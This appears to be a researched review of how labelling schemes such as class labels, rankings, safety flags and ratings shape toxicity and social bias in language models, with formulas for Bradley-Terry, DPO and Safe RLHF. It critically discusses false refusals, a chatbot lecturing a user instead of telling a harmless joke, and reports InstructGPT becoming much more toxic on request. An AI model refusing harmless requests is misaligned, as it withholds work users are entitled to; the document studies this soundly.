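# How Ranking, Span Marking and Context Labels Shape Bias and Toxicity in Language Models

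## From a human label to a model's behaviour

Language models learn to write from very large collections of text that contain insults, slurs and stereotypes. Developers who want a model to produce less of this need a way to identify it. They mostly rely on annotators, who are people or, increasingly, other models, to read and judge examples. A label is one such judgement about one text. Older datasets usually use class labels, which assign the whole text to a single category such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Annotators can also rank several responses to the same request, rate a response on a scale, mark the harmful words, or judge a text in view of who wrote it and to whom. These methods record different information, and information missing from a label cannot guide the training that uses it.

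### Toxicity and social bias

Toxicity is rude, disrespectful, threatening or hateful language, though researchers differ on exactly what it includes. The most influential definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose Perspective API has scored text for toxicity free of charge since 2017. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But its annotators could apply the label if a comment met either condition, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which suggests that such posts keep some readers there. Raters in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices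 Matter?* (2026) used a definition that doesn't mention people leaving. It covers language that is rude, disrespectful, offensive or "discriminatory toward individuals or groups", so it includes some of what other researchers treat separately as social bias.

Social bias is stereotyped, demeaning or unequal treatment of people by group. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) divides it into representational harms, such as stereotyping and derogatory language, and allocational harms, meaning direct or indirect discrimination. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists quality of service as a separate dimension, which would cover a model that works worse for speakers of one dialect. The benchmark paper *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" and measures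 it across many outputs, for instance by how often a model mentions each group. This kind of bias may not be visible in any single text. If a model writes a thousand stories about engineers and none includes a woman, the set shows bias even if each story is unobjectionable on its own.

Toxicity and social bias overlap when an insult targets a group, as a slur does. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) distinguishes bias, which is a difference in how a model treats one group and another, from toxicity, which is a property of the text itself, whichever group it mentions. Each can occur without the other, as examples from Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya's *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022) show. Someone who swears about the worst experience of their life writes a toxic comment that mentions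 no group. The comment "All Asian people are bad drivers" is biased because it attributes a fault to a whole group, though it contains no rude words.

Sahoo and colleagues also checked 5,409 online comments with a value of at least 0.5 for identity attacks in Jigsaw's data. Their annotators found bias in 4,325 of them and none in the other 1,084, a fifth of the total. Because the researchers looked only above that cut-off, the count doesn't measure bias in comments with lower values, where one would expect to find the polite stereotypes.

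### One request, four responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about their new neighbours, who come from a named country. The chatbot could answer in at least four ways, and an annotator has to label each answer toxic or not toxic.

| Response | Likely class label | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A: a joke with a slur for people from that country | toxic | It insults a group |
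| B: a politely worded joke that people from there never pay their share | not toxic | It stereotypes a group |
| C: a refusal, with a lecture on prejudice | not toxic | It withholds a harmless joke and scolds the user |
| D: a joke about the chaos of moving house | not toxic | Nothing |

The label separates A from the rest but gives B, C and D the same value. That value is correct for C, since a lecture is not toxic. But C is a false refusal, meaning it refuses a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one, and none of the annotator's available answers can record this. B is less clear-cut. If the instructions include the word "discriminatory", an annotator might well mark B as toxic, but then A and B would carry the same label, and the difference between a slur and a courteous stereotype would be lost.

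Toxicity detectors, models that score or flag text but do not write it, can easily miss texts like B. Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues (2023), in *FairPrism*, collected 5,000 AI-written texts about gender or sexuality and had three annotators judge each one. The annotators rated stereotyping (applying a widely held, overgeneralised view to a group, whether flattering or not) separately from demeaning content (insulting or disrespecting the group). Detoxify, an open detector trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, caught 52% of the texts that were only demeaning and 25% of those that only stereotyped. A second detector, a ByT5 model that its developers had tuned for hate speech, showed the opposite pattern, catching 46% of the texts that were only demeaning and 64% of those that only stereotyped. The two detectors' overall F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, were almost the same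 at 0.60 and 0.58. Detectors are therefore not inevitably weak on stereotypes, but a single overall score can hide that weakness. A text counted as harmful if even one of its three annotators thought so, which leaves some of the misses open to dispute.

### The annotation scheme and what agreement measures

An annotation scheme consists of the question annotators answer, the answers they may give and the material they see. All three affect the result. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, compares this to a survey, with a stimulus and a fixed set of response options. One FairPrism example shows why what annotators see matters. A user writes "You're too pretty to be gay" and the system replies "Thank you!" An annotator who saw only the reply would find nothing objectionable. Likewise, nobody can tell that response C is a needless refusal without seeing the user's request.

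To assign a plain class label, an annotator decides whether a text is toxic, often seeing only the text itself. The label records that yes-or-no decision about the whole text, but not which words prompted it, how bad they were, whom they targeted or how sure the annotator felt. Perspective instead outputs a score between 0 and 1. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the score reflects the model's confidence under an assumed even split of toxic and non-toxic text. It does not measure severity or the share of people who would object. Researchers commonly convert the score into a class label with a cut-off such as 0.7.

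Several annotators usually judge each text, and an aggregation rule, often a majority vote, combines their answers into one label. A majority vote gives a text the same label whether the annotators split two to one or all agreed.

Agreement is how often annotators give the same answer, corrected for chance. The correction matters because most text is not toxic, and two people who say "not toxic" nearly every time will match nearly every time. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, write as

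κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance alone would produce. Say two annotators read 100 comments, each marks 10 as toxic, and they give the same answer on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of comments, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. That lower figure is the fairer description: of the 15 comments that at least one of them found toxic, they agree on only 5. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing answers. On all three measures 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

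Annotator agreement on toxicity labels tends to be well below 1. For the dataset in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), student annotators reached an alpha of 0.56 on toxicity after three rounds of training. High agreement would not have proved their labels right, because annotators who all overlook polite stereotypes will all agree that response B is fine.

### Routes from a label into a model

Labels can affect a model before it is trained. Developers run a detector over the text they plan to train on and drop whatever it flags. The detector thus extends the decisions of a few thousand annotators to billions of sentences that nobody has read. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering with Perspective. Such a filter removes texts like A and leaves texts like B, but it also removes text it should keep. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective over-flags African American English,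 reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content, and they argue that models trained on the filtered text become worse at understanding the communities concerned.

After the general training, developers collect a smaller set of requests with approved responses and fine-tune the model to imitate those responses. Annotators may write the responses or rewrite bad ones. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes both, among other forms of feedback. If "not toxic" is the only test for approval, B, C and D all pass, and the model learns to stereotype politely, to lecture and to joke about removal vans in whatever proportions the examples contain.

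In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators judge a model's responses, typically by choosing the better of two, and a reward model learns to predict those judgements as a score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes learning from human preferences as the de facto method for this later stage of training, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) remarks on how much power the method gives annotators. A reward model that had learned only from class labels would score B, C and D about equally, so training would not move the language model from the lecture to the harmless joke.

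Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Developers can build these pairs from class labels by setting a non-toxic response against a toxic one. If A is the worse response and B the better, the pair ranks the two correctly on toxicity, but training on it teaches the model to favour a stereotype.

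A detector can also run alongside a finished model, checking the user's request, the response or both, and blocking what it flags. The language model itself does not change. False alarms are a known risk. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the identity term, and a detector with the same flaw might block the neighbour request because it mentions a nationality, before the model could produce D. Newer detectors such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input each time they run, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition.

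These routes can affect one another. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective, and found that 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. When the same detector does both, its errors become hard to see, since jokes like B would pass the filter and a model that learned to produce them would still be scored as non-toxic. Perspective's scores have also changed over time. When researchers ran a standard set of test prompts through a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. The service shuts down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so further checks of this kind will soon be impossible.

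### How instructions and layout change the labels

All of these routes take the labels as given, but the same people would have labelled the same texts differently under another scheme. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the criteria question with only a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to it.

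| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition disagreed as much as those who judged by feeling, and about the same posts. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators split two to one, so agreement would probably be higher in every group on ordinary posts, but this choice does not explain the gap between the groups.

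Röttger and colleagues call the personal question descriptive annotation and the rule-based one prescriptive, and they hold that neither is better in general. Descriptive labels show the range of opinion, while prescriptive labels train a model to apply one policy, which anyone can then read and criticise. Kirk and colleagues document both approaches at AI laboratories. Google wrote detailed safety guidelines for the annotators of its dialogue model LaMDA, while Anthropic's early work mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In the neighbour example, a guideline on stereotypes would settle the label for B, which otherwise depends on the annotator.

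Even with fixed definitions, the layout of the questions affects which labels annotators choose. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of one task, all with the same 3,000 tweets. When both categories appeared on a single screen, annotators chose hate speech in 26.8% of their judgements. The figure was 33.5% when they judged a whole batch of tweets for hate speech and then the same batch for offensive language. Reversing that order lowered hate speech to 31.8% and raised offensive language from 54.4% to 59.0%. Tiredness in the second batch may partly explain the difference. Beck reports a similar drift within a task, with annotators becoming slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they judged more tweets.

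Kern and colleagues then trained detectors on each version of the labels. Tested on judgements from all five layouts together, the detectors for offensive language reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of between 77.2% and 80.2%. Detectors trained on labels from the single-screen layout scored lowest for offensive language, but not for hate speech. The researchers suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Detectors did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from another. Layout therefore affected the trained models, but the effect was modest compared with the effect of detailed guidelines on agreement.

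### Models as annotators

The annotator can also be a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a short list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. A preference model is then trained on AI-made comparisons between answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the principles replace human annotations of harmlessness in particular. Judgements about toxicity and bias fall under harmlessness. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback goes further by having an off-the-shelf language model choose between responses. Its developers reported results comparable to those from human labels for summaries and dialogue. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes among the more recent methods rubrics, written by people or models, that a model applies when it scores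 a response.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes panels of models that label conversations using a long written definition for each category. People write the definitions and resolve the cases on which the models disagree. Combining panels with detailed definitions cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. The models also followed the definitions more closely than human annotators, who relied on intuition and tended to choose one label where several applied. The results are good evidence that the labels are consistent, but whether they are right depends on the definitions. If the definitions omit polite stereotypes, a panel can pass response B unanimously, and no disagreement will alert anyone to the case.

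Models are also sensitive to the design of the labelling task, arguably more so than people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the human rate of offensive labels by about 6 percentage points but raised the models' rate by nearly 3, so a trial run with people is a poor guide to how a model will respond. Reiter and colleagues trained no detectors on these labels, and how far the differences would carry into a trained model remains untested.

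In many projects, a model proposes labels and a person checks them, but this check can be less reliable than it seems. In an experiment by Beck, annotators were less likely to correct a supposedly AI-generated label when they also had to supply the right value. The people most sceptical of AI were the best at catching errors.

The direction of the shift from human to model labelling is easier to establish than its size. In October 2025 *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* still treated human preferences as the standard basis for the later stages of training. Within a year, several groups were describing pipelines in which people write definitions and models write the labels. Those pipelines demonstrate that a laboratory can hand most of its harmlessness labelling to models, but they don't establish how much any particular laboratory has handed over. The amount probably differs between routine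 cases and disputed ones like response B.

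## Ranking responses: what a comparison records

A class label describes one response by itself. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better, and a ranking puts several responses in order. An annotator who ranks the four answers to the neighbour request as D, C, B, A puts the harmless joke first, then the lecture, then the polite stereotype, although all three had the label "not toxic".

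Developers usually break a ranking into comparisons before training. K responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six: D over C, B and A; C over B and A; and B over A. Ranking is an efficient way to collect data because one ranking produces many comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

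The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, though. Comparing four responses two at a time takes six separate judgements, which can be made in 64 ways, including circular ones in which B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A ranking allows only 24 of these. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, matching its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices.

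### From comparisons to scores

A ranking gives an order without distances. It looks the same whether D is far better than C or only just better. To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which every response has a hidden score and its chance of winning depends on the gap between two scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

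Here r_i and r_j are the scores of responses i and j, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The model therefore estimates the gap from how consistently annotators prefer one response to the other. If they prefer B to A 88 times out of 100, the gap is about 2. One drawback is that the model assigns a large gap to a small difference if every annotator notices it.

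A reward model learns to supply these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L_R = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ].

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the response that won and y_l is the one that lost. r_φ(x, y) is the score that a reward model with adjustable parameters φ gives to response y, and E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. The loss for a single comparison is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the average loss, so it tends to raise the winners' scores relative to the losers'.

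DPO skips the reward model. To derive its loss, Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. They show that the ideal solution gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of writing y in reply to x, and β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the reference. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

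r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Since Z(x) is the same for both responses, it cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only language models:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ].

Here π_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ. Each of the two inner logarithms measures how much more likely that model is than the reference to write a given response. The loss falls as the winner's logarithm increases relative to the loser's.

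### The missing zero point

Because only differences count, adding the same constant c to every score changes nothing:

σ( (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) ) = σ(r_i − r_j).

The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant predict the same preferences and lead to the same ideal language model. So comparisons alone cannot establish whether the responses to a prompt are all acceptable or all unacceptable.

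Suppose the chatbot has produced only A, the slur, and B, the polite stereotype. The annotator has to choose one and picks B. Scores of −1 for A and 1 for B fit that choice, but so do scores of −101 and −99, which might represent two dreadful jokes, and scores of 99 and 101. Each pair of scores gives B an 88% chance of being preferred and produces the same loss, so further comparisons between A and B can't settle which pair is right. Adding D, the harmless joke, would help because it would be preferred to B and training would then favour it. But the comparisons still wouldn't show whether D was good enough.

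The formulas imply that if the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, the score gap is 2 and β is 1, the ideal trained model writes B about 7.4 times as often as A. This is a limited improvement, because the model writes the stereotype more often than the slur. However, an annotator who picks the funnier of two harmless jokes gives training the same kind of signal.

Developers can set a zero point afterwards with other data. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their reward scores so that the example responses their labellers wrote averaged 0. A score of 0 then meant that a response was about as good as a typical example, which is useful for training but doesn't separate acceptable text from unacceptable text.

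### One choice, several reasons

A comparison also does not record why the annotator preferred one response. Given B, the stereotyping joke, and C, the lecture, one annotator may prefer C because it insults nobody, and another may prefer B because it at least answers the request. If C wins, the data do not show whether the annotator objected to the stereotype or favored the refusal, and the reward model can learn the difference only from patterns across many other pairs. Similarly, D could beat C because it is more helpful or because it does not scold, and the comparison would not show which.

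Instructions can decide such conflicts without being visible in the individual answers. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore choose B in one stage and C in the other while following the instructions.

Combining several qualities in one question also seems to make annotators less consistent. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety and, for comparison, a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on the overall preference. Quality inspectors approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

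One remedy is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote a justification for each choice. The researchers then trained a model to write such a justification before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. A version trained to name only the winner scored 90.0, and a conventional reward model trained on the comparisons scored 91.5. Training on written reasons in this way lowered the score, though the reasons may still help people audit a dataset.

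### Strength of preference and ties

Annotators can also say how much better the winner is. Wang and colleagues let them rate either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They left out a tie because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. This option came closest to an absolute judgement, but the researchers excluded those answers from the final dataset.

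Three to five annotators usually judged each pair. Their raw agreement on direction and strength together was 0.489, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference was close to zero raised it to 0.878. Because this filtering removed much of the disagreement, 0.489 is the better guide to how consistently people make these judgements.

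Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. In the first, the winner's score has to exceed the loser's by a margin:

L_margin = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) − m ) ].

In the second, a strong preference simply counts for more:

L_scaled = −E[ m · log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ].

| Loss | RewardBench overall | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 90.5 |
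| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 |

The safety part of the benchmark tests whether a model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it. Both losses improved that score, but with the margin loss, scores elsewhere fell by as much as the safety score rose. Recording the strength of a preference would be useful in the neighbour example, where an annotator could say that D is much better than A but B is only slightly better. Strength ratings still don't provide a zero point, because both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores.

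Ties raise a different problem, because the standard loss needs a winner. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) let annotators call two responses equal, and people did so in 30.9% of 500 comparisons. The figure was 47.1% when GPT-3.5 did the labelling, partly because the researchers counted a pair as equal whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the model's answer. They dropped every tied pair before training their reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that can use ties, but a tie still doesn't record whether both responses were toxic or both were harmless.

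### A separate safety flag

A comparison alone doesn't show whether either response is safe, so Dai and colleagues had annotators first mark each response, read together with its prompt, as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and both responses in a pair could be unsafe.

These flags train a cost model, which resembles a reward model except that higher scores mean more harm. For a single comparison its loss is

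−log σ( C(y_w) − C(y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · C(y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · C(y_l) ),

where C is the cost and y_w, confusingly, is now the more harmful response. The flag s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the familiar Bradley-Terry comparison. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one that sits exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0.

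With these terms, adding a constant does change the loss. Suppose annotators flag both A and B as unsafe. Costs of 3 for A and 1 for B have the same gap as costs of 1 and −1, but the negative cost classes B as safe, so the term for B's flag rises from 0.31 to 1.31. The language model then trains to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a fixed limit. That limit would be meaningless if the zero point could move. After the first round of training, the cost model correctly predicted the flag for 95.62% of test responses and the more harmful response in 74.47% of pairs.

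*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the first term forces the cost model to treat one of two harmless responses as less safe. In the neighbour example, C and D would have to differ in cost although neither harms anyone. In principle the flags should keep both costs below 0, but the paper gives examples of safe responses that Dai and colleagues' cost model scored as unsafe. It proposes learning from labels on individual responses instead of comparisons. Dai and colleagues had tested a similar idea, using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their combined method. Comparisons therefore seem to add something useful to the flags, even if they distort the costs of some harmless responses.

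A flag also depends on someone deciding what counts as harm. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their labellers whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class. The answers helped them evaluate models, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

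Annotators can instead mark harmless responses as part of the ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of students judged responses from three small language models to 984 prompts meant to draw out harmful text. Each pair ranked the three responses to a prompt from 1 to 3, with 3 the most harmful, and gave 0 to any response that was not harmful. Harm included biased and offensive language as well as other problems, such as encouraging illegal acts and leaking personal information. The students found responses from Mistral harmful for 58% of prompts, from MPT for 61% and from StableLM for 49%. Without the zeros, the ranking would have shown that StableLM was the least harmful of the three, but not that about half its responses were harmful.

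The scale is hard to analyse because a 1 marks the least harmful response in the set 1, 2, 3 but the most harmful in the set 0, 0, 1. Atil and colleagues therefore used rank-biased overlap, which scores the similarity of two rankings from 0 to 1, instead of the usual measures of agreement. The students' rankings scored 0.66 against those of two experts on a sample of 85 prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024, scored between 0.53 and 0.60 against the students on the full set, and the models judged fewer responses harmful than the students did. Because each pair of students settled on a joint answer, the study can't show how often individual students would have disagreed.

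### Separate rankings for harm and helpfulness

The other way to recover lost information is to ask for more than one ranking. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, did this on a large scale, with the annotation scheme that Dai and colleagues also used. Annotators first checked each response against the 14 categories of harm, one of which covers discrimination and stereotypes, and flagged it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. A safe response always had to rank above an unsafe one for harmlessness. For the neighbour request, the likely answers are:

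| Pair | One overall choice | Safer | More helpful | Safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | Either | Both unsafe |
| B and C | Depends on the annotator | C | B | B unsafe, C safe |
| C and D | D | Either | D | Both safe |

The scheme records much of the information that a single choice leaves out. It shows that B ranked above A but was still not acceptable, and that C is safe but does not meet the user's need.

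The larger version of BeaverTails contains 333,963 annotated prompt-response pairs, and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on the safety flag, 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. If these are plain rates of matching answers, chance alone would give about 50% in each case, and kappa would be roughly 0.63 for the flag but only 0.25 and 0.22 for the two rankings. Annotators agreed much more often on whether a response was harmful than on which of two was more harmful. Agreement on the separate rankings was also close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues found for a single overall choice, so splitting the question does not guarantee high agreement.

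Ji and colleagues trained one model on the separate rankings and another on a single mixed ranking. GPT-4 judged the first more harmless than the original model on 82.57% of prompts, and the second on 68.64%. But the training algorithms also differed, so the annotation scheme may account for only part of the difference. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses the models that learned from these rankings to score the helpfulness and harmfulness of newer systems.

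A successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), sorts responses into 19 categories of harm and adds three levels of severity, from minor to severe. Its guidelines treat a single negative comment about a group in an informal setting as minor discrimination, and foul language or a verbal attack as a minor insult. A and B would therefore probably fall into different categories at the same level. Annotators still had to choose the safer of two responses at the same level. In one published example, both responses explain how to break into a government database and both are labeled "severe", yet one was ranked as less harmful. In a dataset that recorded only the comparison, that response would appear as the one to imitate.

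Neither ranking records tone. The guidelines for helpfulness rank a refusal that gives reasons and safety advice above a plain "Sorry, I can't help you." That may be sensible for their example, a request about using acid to hurt people. But if annotators applied the same rule to the neighbour request, they would rank a lecture like C above a brief refusal.

For each response, annotators saw GPT-4's labels and analysis before making their own judgement. Agreement among GPT-4, annotators, inspectors, project managers and researchers ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These rates look much better than those for BeaverTails, but they compare different groups of people. Seeing GPT-4's answer first may also have raised agreement, since Beck found that annotators can be reluctant to correct a supposed AI label.

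The dataset also contains a single overall preference for the same pairs, which allows a closer test of separate rankings. Across three starting models, training on two rankings rather than one raised the harmlessness win rate by 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points. The training algorithm also differed again, so even these modest gains may not come entirely from the annotation.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

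Ratings are not a safe substitute for comparisons, even though comparisons lack a zero point. Preferences can be worked out from ratings on a scale, so that a response rated 5 beats one rated 4, but people often give inconsistent answers across the two formats.

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave the same result, counting ties, for only 40.6% of pairs. Most of the conflicts were mild, since in about 45% of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when a scale has only seven points. The formats chose opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those for which both gave a winner. The responses in conflicting pairs tended to be close in quality, and the researchers suggest that people then let one attribute, such as accuracy, decide the comparison.

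Some of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons could be disagreement between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same 33 annotators rate and compare responses at different times. The 720 items came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. An annotator's ratings and comparisons agreed on 60% of items, or 88% if "no preference" counted as compatible with either answer. Annotators contradicted themselves on the remaining 12%, close to the 14.2% that Bansal and colleagues found.

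Dsouza and Kovatchev also found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Kappa between annotators for the preferred response was 0.40 when they compared responses and 0.38 when the researchers inferred the preference from ratings. Annotators disagreed about different items in the two formats, with a correlation of only 0.2, so an item that looks ambiguous in one format may be clear in the other.

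The match was closer in Wang and colleagues' data, where strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Their annotators rated both responses immediately before comparing them, which encourages consistency, and the researchers discarded outliers and averaged the remaining answers. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Comparisons evidently capture differences too small to show on a five-point scale. The best reward models in the study learned first from ratings and then from comparisons, and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, slightly above the 93.0 achieved with helpfulness ratings alone.

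The format used to test responses also affects which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. People judged the selected responses against those of a reference model. When they compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When they rated responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, and the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A test that uses the same format as the training data can therefore make that format look better than it is.

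## What models trained on comparisons learn about toxicity

InstructGPT was an early test of how training on rankings affects toxic output. Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on labellers' own responses to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and used it for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, did the labelling. The researchers chose them partly for their ability to recognise sensitive text, but usually only one of them judged each comparison, and the instructions put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness.

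### InstructGPT with and without instructions

To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that ranges from harmless to very toxic. They sampled evenly across that range, so the scores are higher than a typical sample would give. The models saw each opening on its own, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The average Perspective scores for the largest models were:

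| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on written responses only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. When it was told to be respectful, its average toxicity was 16% lower than GPT-3's, and the researchers reported about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Labellers who rated completions of 1,729 openings found the same pattern both without an instruction and with the respectful one. When told to be offensive, InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3, even when the opening was harmless.

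This is roughly what one would expect from labellers who put helpfulness first. They reward a response for doing what the user asked, and a model that learns this will be polite or abusive on request. The model trained only on written responses scored 0.256 when told to be offensive, so most of the increase seems to come from the later stage, which used the rankings. The two models aren't perfectly comparable, because InstructGPT started from a version trained for less time and also continued training on ordinary text. But a version trained without the ordinary text scored 0.427, so that text doesn't explain the increase.

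The rankings may also have contained little abuse to learn from. Labellers flagged any response that denigrated a protected class, but such responses to customers' prompts were too rare for the researchers to detect a difference between models.

In the human ratings, the model trained only on written responses was the least toxic. Labellers also found its completions the least plausible and liked them least. The researchers suspect that many were very short or garbled, which could explain the low toxicity, since even an empty completion would be rated non-toxic.

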